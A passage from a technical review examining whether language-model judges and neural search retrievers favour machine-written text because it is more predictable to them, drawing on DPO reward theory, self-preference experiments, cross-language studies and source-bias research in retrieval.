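The other vendor's text is the easiest for the judge to predict because it nearly always uses the word to which the judge assigns the higher probability. This holds even though that model's word frequencies differ from the judge's much more than the human's do. Familiarity can therefore predict that a judge will prefer another company's text to human text, and even to its own.

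But this can't hold for every judge at once. When the other vendor's model is the judge, its own text has a perplexity of 1.22, the first model's text 3.42 and the human text 6.16. In a full table of writers and judges, each writer's entropy has the same weight in the average for own text as in the average for other models' text, so the two averages differ only by the average divergence between models, which is never negative. Averaged over all judges, own text must therefore be at least as predictable as other models' text.

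If judges' preferences rise steadily with predictability, familiarity predicts that judges will show some preference for their own text on average, unless the models all write alike. Żatuchin's near-zero estimate fits this prediction only if the divergence between the five models has little effect on their choices.

Two details of real experiments complicate the formula. First, the judge reads a text in a different context from the one it was written in, so the divergence is above zero even for the judge's own text. GPT-4, for example, wrote its listings from source material that the judges never saw. Context can have a large effect. When Li and colleagues gave their Qwen model a system prompt for academic users, its log-probabilities favored the answer that suited academics 77% of the time. With a system prompt for entertainment, they favored that answer only 30% of the time.

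Second, the formula assumes that the writer samples words at exactly the probabilities it assigns them. But developers often use settings that favor likely words. If the judge in the example always wrote the more likely word, its text would have a perplexity of 1/0.6, or 1.67, slightly below the other vendor's 1.70.

### Is machine text predictable to other models?

The two-word example works because the other vendor's model has low entropy, and there is reason to expect that low entropy is what matters for a base model. As Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) note in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, minimizing next-word prediction loss is the same as minimizing the divergence between the training text and the model. Human text should therefore be only slightly harder for a well-trained base model to predict than the text's entropy requires. Machine text can still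 be much easier to predict if it is less varied than human text.

Researchers who build detectors for machine text have long relied on its being predictable to language models. *ChatGPT or Human?* (2023) describes a simple method: compute each text's perplexity under GPT-2, a model that predates ChatGPT, find the best cutoff on some labeled examples, and classify everything below it as machine-written. GPT-2 did not write the ChatGPT text, so the method only makes sense if machine text is predictable to models other than the one that wrote it. *MAGE* (2023), which collected text by people and many models, found a notably lower average perplexity for the machine text, but also a lot of overlap. Detectors mistook predictable human text for machine text, and paraphrasing blurred the difference further.

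The difference still appears in recent work, with similar limits. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 30.2 on machine text and 40.0 on human text in a sample of 200. The machine text was also harder to compress with a standard file-compression program, so it wasn't simply more repetitive. According to the paper, models may choose safe continuations while using a wider vocabulary than people.

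Predictability varied widely in that sample, with standard deviations of 12.2 and 19.3. If it were normally distributed for both kinds of text, a judge that always chose the more predictable text from a random human-machine pair would choose the machine text about 67% of the time, well below the 89% for GPT-4's product listings. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 was not one of the judges and the texts were not product listings.

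A more refined detector in the same paper, which uses a ratio of perplexities, was right only 50.3% of the time. Its ranking score was 0.217, where 0.5 means guessing, so the ratio separated human from machine text to some extent, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector assumes. The relation between perplexity and authorship evidently depends on how one measures it.

It also depends on which model wrote the text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes. These changes differed between human text and text from several models, but most of the detector's errors involved a single model family, Cohere's. Machine text therefore tends to be predictable to other models, but this tendency is only weak evidence about whether GPT-4's listings are predictable to Llama in particular.

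### Preference training rewards a ratio

So far the argument has used only next-word prediction. Post-training with a reward model adds a direct mathematical link between probability and reward, but that link may not support the familiarity explanation.

The usual procedure looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, normally the same model before preference training. It maximizes

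average reward − β × KL(π‖reference)

The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. For a prompt x and a response y, the best possible model is

π(y|x) = reference(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, rewrite the objective as β ln Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from the formula's model. Training can't change the first part, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π matches the formula. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

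r(x,y) = β × ln( π(y|x) / reference(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train a model on preference data without a separate reward model. The scaled log-ratio that remains is the model's implicit reward.

This reward measures how much more likely the response has become during preference training, whatever its likelihood was before. Take two responses of 50 tokens each, with β = 0.1:

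| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, trained model | −50 | −60 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −52 | −70 |
| Difference | 2 | 10 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The trained model is about 22,000 times as likely to write response 1 as response 2, and response 1 has a perplexity of 2.7, against 3.3 for response 2. Yet response 2 has the higher reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 69% chance of winning. A judge that followed its own implicit reward would therefore choose response 2, the less familiar text.

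The same formula makes one part of the familiarity explanation more plausible. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that perfect training multiplies the odds between two responses by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer the first. If 60% of raters prefer an answer with a list and β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. A model that wrote lists half the time before training would write them about 98% of the time afterward. Mild preferences can therefore turn varied output into low-entropy output. If several vendors' raters share the same mild preferences, their models will also make many of the same choices, and each will easily predict the others' text.

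Real training falls well short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues tested how often preference-tuned models give the preferred of two answers the higher likelihood. Most did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored 53% or 54% with a correction for length and 40% to 42% without one. The reference model is part of the reason. If it initially gives the worse answer a much higher likelihood, even a factor of 58 may not reverse the order, and in practice DPO rarely reversed it.

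*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) found much the same on a model's training data. After DPO, the preferred answer was the more likely one in only about half of the pairs. The loss can improve even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, an effect that *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. Suppose both answers start at a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the preferred one to −53 and the other to −60. With β = 0.1, the preferred answer is now ahead by 0.7 reward points, and the loss improves because it depends only on this lead. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both answers also fell on test data.

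SimPO itself is an exception. Meng and colleagues designed it to drop the reference model and use the average log-probability per token as the reward:

r(x,y) = β × (average log-probability) = −β × ln(perplexity)

For the two responses in the table, with β = 2, this gives −2.0 and −2.4, so the more predictable response now has the higher reward. In a model trained this way, lower perplexity always means higher implicit reward. The prediction for any given assistant therefore depends on its training recipe, which vendors often do not disclose.

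### Predictable text and human taste

Likelihood could still influence verdicts indirectly. If people prefer predictable text, a judge that has learned human taste will prefer it too. But people seem to like predictability only up to a point.

Meister and colleagues review earlier evidence for this. Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that choosing the most probable continuations produces dull, generic text, and Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that ratings rise with probability up to a point and then fall. In machine translation, the single most probable output is often an empty string.

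Meister and colleagues propose that good text carries about as much information as the average text, so its negative log-probability should be close to the model's entropy. They tested this with stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from another model, BART, generated with several methods ranging from always picking the most likely word to random sampling. Five annotators rated each of 200 examples per method and task. Highly rated texts were close to the entropy more often than chance would predict, and most of the worst-rated texts were too predictable.

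This taste would change the ranking in the two-word example. The judge's own text is exactly at the judge's entropy of 0.67, the human text is 0.08 above it and the other vendor's text is 0.14 below, so the judge would rank its own text first, the human text second and the other vendor's text last. Familiarity then explains a preference for another vendor's text over human text only if judges keep rewarding predictability beyond the level where people stop. That would fit the product experiment, where people mostly rejected GPT-4's listings and models chose them, but nobody has shown that the listings were too predictable for human readers.

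GPT-2 and BART are old, and neither is an assistant. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Llama 2 7B after preference training. They sampled 2,000 texts with each of 25 settings, then compared each text's reward-model score with its log-probability under the model before preference training. The correlation was 0.38 across individual texts, but −0.93 when they averaged over large collections of texts.

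The reversal follows from the formula for the best model. The log-probability of a response under the trained model is its log-probability under the reference model plus r/β, minus a constant. In a large sample from the trained model, the average of this sum is close to a fixed value, so if one part is higher on average, the other must be lower. This constraint does not apply to individual texts, and among them the more probable ones also tended to score higher.

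Even if judges prefer the more predictable texts within each writer's output, averaging each writer's texts could make less predictable writers look more popular. However, Tan and colleagues measured quality with a reward model, so their result describes what the training rewarded, which may not match what readers like.

### Implicit rewards and prompted verdicts

A model's judgments, when someone asks for them, need not match its implicit reward, even if that reward is perfect. Computing the reward requires both the trained model and the reference model, and the judge has no access to the reference model. DPO on ordinary answers also never trains the model to give a verdict such as "A" or "B".

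Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared Mistral 7B's implicit reward with its prompted scores. They trained the model with DPO on its own judgments for three rounds. In every round, the two measures disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. This held even for pairs from the training data, which an earlier version of the same model had labeled. The researchers had to add a separate term to the loss to bring the two measures closer together. Mistral 7B is a small model with only brief training as a judge, so the disagreement may be smaller in better judges.

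Implicit rewards also depend more on a response's exact tokens than explicit rewards do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models and the same data. The explicit kind computed a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, the implicit reward models were usually less accurate than the explicit ones because of their greater dependence on exact tokens. A third kind, which uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, behaved like the explicit one. It is the closest of the three to a prompted judge, so a judge's verdict may depend less on exact wording than its perplexity does.

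Implicit rewards are generally mediocre judges. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 55.4, while an explicit reward model of the same size averaged 70.0.

Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a model can learn to reward correct answers over incorrect ones while still assigning them very low probability. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new cases, but the model produced no correct routes when it had to write them itself.

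Linguists have compared models' verdicts with their probabilities more systematically, using pairs of sentences where only one is acceptable. A later study supports the claim in the title of *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Asking the models and comparing the probabilities both usually identified the acceptable sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly beyond chance, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement.

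Song and colleagues also found that a model's verdicts follow its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random start. If the same is true of judgments about quality, a judge has no special access to its own perplexity, and its verdicts would follow probabilities that similar models share. This would be consistent with a preference that judges share, but it would be a problem for the idea that judges favor their own text because it is uniquely familiar to them. However, the experiment tested grammar, and likelihood is more closely related to grammatical correctness than to good style. For answers in different languages, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity.

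The newest of these comparisons, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), varied the style of the text. It tested 17 models on sentences with one stressed word. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a fine answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Probabilities were more accurate than chance in every model and more accurate than prompting in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, however, prompting was far more accurate.

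Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type for emphasis unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities is noisy. The prompted judge only has to compare the two sentences it is given. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals with random strings of symbols around the stressed word. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for the probability comparison. Capable judges can therefore recognize the better of two texts even in a format they would hardly ever produce, which would be difficult if they judged by familiarity alone.

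## Measuring how predictable a text is to its judge

Researchers can test the familiarity explanation by computing how predictable each text is to the judge and checking whether more predictable texts get better verdicts. By mid-2024, two papers had reported that they do. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that judges built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B gave likely sentences higher scores than people did, and unlikely sentences lower ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a preference for low-perplexity summaries, which they called familiarity bias. Wataoka and colleagues then used the same pattern to explain why judges favor their own text.

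### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. It contained 33,000 conversations, each with a human verdict. Eight models whose answers appear in the data served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 12 or 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured own-model preference as a difference between two rates of agreement with people:

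bias = agreement when people prefer the judge's answer − agreement when people prefer the rival's answer

GPT-4's two rates, 94.5% and 42.5%, give it a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight.

A judge that writes well can score high on this measure without being biased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and GPT-4 and people each pick the worse answer 8% of the time, independently of each other. When people choose the rival's answer, they are wrong more often than right, so GPT-4 usually disagrees with them and is usually right to. GPT-4 then agrees with people 91.6% of the time when they choose its answer and 39.7% of the time when they choose the rival's, which gives a "bias" of 0.52 even though GPT-4 doesn't favor its own answers. The overall counts suggest a modest effect. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of the 2,238 pairs that included one, and people chose it in 88%.

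The same arithmetic lowers the scores of weak writers, because many of their few wins are mistakes by the human raters. This may be why three of the weaker judges, from the OpenAssistant, Dolly and StableLM projects, had negative scores, as if they undervalued their own answers. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it was a strong writer but scored near zero.

Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable each answer was to the judge, given the user's question. They used people's choices as a baseline, which is useful because predictable answers may also be better. Four of the six open judges (Koala, the OpenAssistant model and two sizes of Vicuna) favored the more predictable answer more than people did.

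When the difference in perplexity was the same, who wrote the text mattered little, except with Dolly and StableLM as judges. The OpenAssistant model still fits the theory poorly. It favored predictable text more than people did, and its own text was especially predictable to it, yet its preference for its own text was negative.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the most biased judge, or from GPT-3.5, so they tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models instead. All of these models favored low-perplexity answers more than people did. They judged only other models' answers, so the result also bears on shared preference. However, every answer in the dataset came from a model, and a judge that favors the more predictable of two machine-written answers may not favor machine-written text over human text.

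The researchers' own interpretation of GPT-4's verdicts is closer to the learned-style explanation. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may choose between answers of similar quality by how well they match its own policies.

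### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference with a design that keeps differences in writing ability from skewing the result. Four judges, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compared answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw all six pairings of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own output, so a judge's "own family" here means the other models in its family.

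An answer got one point for winning in both orders and half a point if the verdict changed with the order. The average score a judge gives a family depends on how good that family's answers are and how much extra credit the judge gives them. The table shows two attempts to isolate the extra credit.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support its judge gives other families | Difference within the judge | Support from other judges | Difference between judges |
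|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 5.7 | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 16.0 | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 5.8 | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The differences are in percentage points, and some don't match the rounded percentages exactly. Only the difference within the judge includes the quality of the family's answers. In symbols, where the strengths of the four families average zero:

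difference within the judge = 4/3 × (family's strength + extra credit)

difference between judges = 4/3 × extra credit

The factor 4/3 comes from comparing one family or judge with the average of the other three. Across the four families, the strength of a family's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the difference within the judge and −0.24 with the difference between judges.

The researchers then tested how much of the extra credit was associated with predictability. They measured the judge's average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters of each answer. Answers from the judge's own family were more predictable, averaging −0.69 against −1.38 for other families. Before the researchers controlled for this difference, belonging to the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of support by 1.35 (coefficient 0.299). Controlling for it reduced the coefficient by 61%, to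 0.116, which multiplies the odds by 1.12. The remaining effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The 61% does not measure how much of the family preference familiarity causes. In this type of statistical model, adding a variable can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. A common cause, such as a family's shared bias toward lists, could also produce both the familiarity and the preference. The analysis controlled for similarity between texts, but its measure captures broad meaning and style and does not isolate lists, markdown or hedging.

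Human-judged quality is a less likely explanation for the family preference. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the analysis changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. But the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The main likelihood analysis also controlled for each family's overall strength, which does not show whether the more predictable answers within a family were also better.

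The effect of predictability was also fairly small. An advantage of one standard deviation in log-probability had a coefficient of 0.144, which raises a text's chance of being preferred in an evenly matched pair from 50% to about 54%. The true effect is probably larger, because 55% of the verdicts changed with the order of the texts and were counted as ties. Among pairs with a consistent verdict, the family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points, although selecting only those pairs could itself distort the result.

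### Perplexity and recognition in the same judges

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested familiarity and self-recognition with the same judges. Twelve models judged one another's output by answering yes or no to individual criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The researchers looked at criteria that the output failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

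ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own output / wrong passes for unrelated models' output

A ratio of 1 means the judge does not favor its own output. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own output on 128 of the 337 tests that output had failed, or 38%. Its rate for unrelated models' output was about 1.9%, a ratio of 20. Part of this gap could arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio was 5.5.

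For the perplexity test, they divided all the outputs a judge had read into four equal groups by perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. The table gives the ratios for nine open models, with 95% intervals. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Judge recognizes its own output | Judge does not recognize it |
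|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

If familiarity fully explained own-model preference, the ratios in the most predictable quarter would be close to 1. They are close to 1 on HealthBench and IFEval, but not on LiveCodeBench. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. For example, one LiveCodeBench ratio in those quarters is 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44.

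Each quarter also covers a wide range of predictability. A judge's own outputs mostly fall into the most predictable quarter, and they may still be more predictable than the other texts in it. Some of the 1.48 could therefore be due to familiarity that the grouping failed to remove.

Recognition separates the cases on LiveCodeBench much more clearly. But on HealthBench, judges showed almost no preference even for output they recognized, and they were stricter with output they did not recognize. On IFEval, the two intervals overlap. These results are also correlations. A judge may say it wrote a program because the program looks correct to it, in which case its opinion of the program affects recognition, not the reverse. Testing the causal direction requires changing how well a judge recognizes its own text, as Panickssery and colleagues did by fine-tuning.

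The ratio was also higher for longer outputs. Between the shortest and longest quarters of a judge's own outputs, it rose from 0.96 to 1.10 on HealthBench and from 0.90 to 5.32 on LiveCodeBench. The researchers suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate. The nine judges in the perplexity and recognition tests did not include GPT-5, by far the most biased judge on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4 was similarly missing from the Chatbot Arena analysis.

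Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity on other grounds. Each of their judges had its own pattern of selecting story constraints, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. Yet own-model preference was no longer significant after controls for selection quality and judge strictness. The argument holds only if the patterns noticeably affected predictability, which is uncertain when all the constraints come from a common pool. The effect of false author labels is harder to explain by familiarity alone, because the labels changed the scores of identical selections.

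### Answers in different languages

Comparing answers in different languages is another way to check whether perplexity can explain a known bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, judges compared a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, often with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most judges favored English answers, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the language.

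English is usually the most common language in training data, so judges might favor English answers simply because they are more predictable. But the correlation between preference and perplexity is −0.3 to −0.4, which means perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the correlation squared), so there may be other causes. Among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained as a multilingual judge, favored an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English answer.

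Perplexity explained the judges' preferences less fully for some languages than for others. Adding the language to the analysis improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Judges can therefore have a preference that is correlated with predictability but not fully explained by it. A preference for assistant style could work the same way, though differences in style are much subtler than differences between languages.

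Errors in measuring perplexity could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose judges respond only to predictability, but the researchers measure it imprecisely. Controlling for that measure then removes only part of predictability's effect, and the rest appears to come from the language. *Fairness or Fluency?* acknowledges this problem. The same problem could also affect the family preference that remained in the Awuni experiment, where the measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

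### Which words count, and after which prompt

A text's perplexity under a given judge depends on what comes before the text and which tokens are included in the average. The opening words are hard to predict when the model has no context. Suppose each of the first five tokens of any text has a negative log-probability of 5, and each later token has one of 1. A text of 10 tokens then averages 3.0, a perplexity of 20, while a text of 200 tokens averages 1.1, a perplexity of 3. Because the longer text has lower perplexity, a judge that only favors long answers would appear to favor predictable ones.

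Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when a model answered a story prompt with the single word "Silence". On its own, the word scored 6.2 units per token, more than three times the average for ordinary stories. They solved the problem by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over the story's tokens only.

Even when a ready-made answer follows a question, its perplexity may be high only because the judge would have phrased the answer differently. To address this, *Fairness or Fluency?* first had each judge answer the question freely. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the ready-made answers in the judge's phrasing, and the researchers computed perplexity over only the words that carried the answer.

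This is sensible for a study of language, but it removes much of the phrasing that distinguishes a chatbot's product description from a human one. The Chatbot Arena and Awuni measurements keep that phrasing. The weak correlation in the language study therefore doesn't rule out a stronger one for differences in style. Even a stronger correlation would not show whether the judge responds to predictability or to the style itself.

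### Predictable stories from another family

The experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini comes closest to testing whether familiarity can produce a preference for other vendors' text. They followed two open model families with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through instruction fine-tuning and DPO. The models at each stage wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories, all written by the other family.

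Instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, made stories from Zephyr and OLMo-2 more predictable even to an unrelated base model. The perplexity of Zephyr's stories fell from 8.2 to 4.9 under OLMo-2's base model, and that of OLMo-2's stories fell from 6.8 to 5.7 under Zephyr's. DPO, a form of preference training, brought no further drop in either case.

The researchers also measured how much easier each story was to predict for a post-trained model than for its base version. Largely the same stories became easier for both model families, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. Familiarity can therefore extend across developers, as it must if it is to explain a preference that their models share.

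The judges' verdicts are a problem for the explanation, however. The researchers estimated how a judge's probability of choosing a story changes with its predictability, holding length constant:

probability of choosing story 1 = a + b × (difference in negative log-probability per token) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge favors the more predictable story. When the judges were asked which story was better, b was −0.057 for the OLMo-2 base model and −0.069 for its final version. For Zephyr, b rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a slight preference for the less predictable story. Only the interval for the OLMo-2 base model excluded zero. Training added less than one point to any judge's preference for predictable stories on a typical pair, and the data rule out an increase of much more than 5 points even on pairs that differ greatly in predictability.

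These estimates allow a rough comparison with the product experiment. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which trained models to make machine text sound human, GPT-2's perplexity was 9.0 on Mistral 7B's rewrites and 23.7 on human text, a difference of 0.96 in average log-probability. With b at −0.069, that difference would raise the machine text's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Even at the far end of the 95% interval, where b is −0.18, the chance would reach only 67%, compared with 89% for GPT-4's text in the product experiment.

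This comparison extrapolates far beyond the data. The judges of the stories were small models, GPT-2 was not one of them, and the corresponding difference for the product listings is unknown. Machine text is also not always more predictable than human text. In *Please Make it Sound like Human*, rewrites by two smaller models had perplexities of about 27, slightly higher than the human text. Still, familiarity would have to affect the judges in the product experiment much more strongly than it affected the story judges to explain most of the product judges' preference.

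To check the judges' competence, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies that had their words shuffled. After instruction fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which text was better, but only 13% of the time when asked which was more creative. The texts and their predictability were the same in both cases, so the verdict must also depend on how the judge interprets the question.

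### Separating predictability from quality

The story experiment has its own weakness, because each pair compared stories from two different stages of training. Stories from later stages are more predictable, but they may also be more polished or more complete. When the researchers controlled for the difference in stage, some of the estimates of b changed sign. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether the judges like or dislike predictability itself.

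A cleaner test would use pairs of stories by the same model that differ in predictability but are equally good. Awuni and colleagues call for this kind of experiment. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of creating such pairs with Zephyr, using an OLMo-2 base model to measure predictability.

Asking Zephyr for a response with a probability below 10% had no clear effect, and if anything the stories became slightly more predictable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, increased the average negative log-probability by 0.77 per token but made the stories worse. The two researchers rated four of these stories and their ordinary counterparts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which. They gave the higher-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the ordinary ones 5 each. One of the higher-temperature stories contradicts itself about a river,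 which appears on a map, then has not existed for centuries, and then must have been erased from the map.

The remaining method was to pair ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. This gave a much smaller difference of 0.18. In the four most extreme pairs, two of the less predictable stories scored 1 and 2 because their plots made no sense. The researchers read eight pairs and preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

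A judge that prefers predictable text isn't necessarily biased, because the less predictable story may be worse. The eight pairs illustrate this possibility, though eight pairs and two raters are too few to establish how predictability and quality are related in general. The researchers never showed these pairs to a model judge, because a judge that chose the predictable story could have been making the same reasonable choice as they did. They suggest using a stronger writer model, or human-written stories that people have already rated for quality.

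## Training experiments with search models

Large judges are expensive to retrain, but search engines use smaller models that show a similar preference for machine-written text. A neural retriever scores how well a document answers a query, and the search engine lists the documents in order of score. Most retrievers in this research turn the query and the document into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and combine them into a score:

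score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

A retriever doesn't write text, so if it favors machine-written text, the reason can't be that it recognizes its own writing. Training a retriever also takes little compute, so researchers can train several copies on different data and compare the results.

### Machine rewrites above human originals

Dai, Zhou and colleagues first reported the preference, which they called source bias, in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages without showing it any queries, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Annotators who did not know the source of each text judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all 50 pairs of abstracts they compared and in 49 of 50 Wikipedia pairs. They also rated the writing as equally good in most pairs. However,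 the annotators were the researchers themselves and their colleagues.

The researchers measured bias as a relative difference:

bias = (human result − machine result) / (average of the two) × 100%

All four retrievers favored machine rewrites over human text, with a bias of −26% to −47% on abstracts and −7% to −52% on Wikipedia passages. For example, ANCE put a relevant human abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant machine rewrite first for 24.7%, a bias of −47%. The four also favored ChatGPT's rewrites of the abstracts. Two re-rankers, which reorder the first list of results, had an even stronger preference.

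Older search methods that only count shared words instead favored the human originals over Llama 2's rewrites, possibly because people had also written the queries. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), the preferences of such methods vary.

Dai and colleagues suggested a version of the familiarity explanation. Many neural retrievers are built on language models such as BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words. The machine rewrites had lower perplexity under BERT than the originals.

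### The causal argument for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to show in *Perplexity-Trap* that low perplexity causes the higher scores. They first had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets.

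They then drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

- source (human or machine) → perplexity
- meaning of the document → perplexity
- meaning of the document and the query → true relevance → score
- perplexity → score

The last arrow is the suspected bias. A plain correlation can't measure it, because a document's meaning affects both its perplexity and its score. Wang and colleagues therefore used a two-stage regression, with source as what statisticians call an instrument:

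stage 1: perplexity = a₁ + β₁ × source + remainder

stage 2: score = a₂ + β₂ × (perplexity predicted in stage 1) + remainder

Source is 1 for a machine rewrite and 0 for a human original, and perplexity is on a logarithmic scale. The first stage keeps only the differences in perplexity that come from the source. A negative β₂ means lower perplexity goes with a higher score. The table gives β₂ for six retrievers, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

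| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ANCE | TAS-B | Contriever | coCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 (web search) | −9.32* | −28.15* | −0.52* | −0.96* | −0.02 | −0.69* |
| TREC-COVID (biomedicine) | −1.69* | +2.42 | +0.09 | −0.48* | −0.05* | −0.32* |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | −2.44 | −6.42* | −0.23 | −0.39 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

Ten of the 18 estimates are negative and statistically significant, but only one of those is on SCIDOCS. The sizes of the estimates cannot be compared between retrievers because each retriever scores on its own scale. The two positive estimates are odd, since RoBERTa and ANCE both ranked machine text higher on TREC-COVID. Evidently, the average score of all relevant documents can favor one kind of text while the top of the ranking favors the other.

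The main weakness is an assumption behind the method, that the source affects the score only through perplexity. Because source has just two values, the two stages reduce to a single ratio:

β₂ = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

In one set of runs with ANCE, β₂ was −0.44 and the rewrites' log-perplexity was 0.44 lower than the originals', which implies that the rewrites scored about 0.19 higher. β₂ would still be −0.44 if polish had caused the whole difference in scores and perplexity had no effect. The regression therefore measures the size of machine text's advantage but doesn't identify which property of the text produces it.

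Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the effect. Let L₁ be the loss for guessing masked words, which corresponds to the log-perplexity, and L₂ the negative of the retrieval score. Their theorem states that

gradient of L₂ = K × gradient of L₁

where the gradients are taken with respect to the document's embedding and all entries of K are positive. A small change that makes every word easier to guess therefore also raises the document's score.

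The proof requires three conditions. The averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant document must point in the same direction. The weights of the word-guessing layer must form a semi-orthogonal matrix, which roughly means that they don't distort the embeddings. Relevance training must preserve the match between the embeddings and that layer. The proof also replaces the usual softmax function with a simpler linear one. One prediction of the theorem is that retrievers with better language modeling also rank better, and this held for all the tested retrievers except Contriever.

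The theorem does not depend on which documents the training labels favor, so it does not explain why some retrievers built on BERT would prefer human text.

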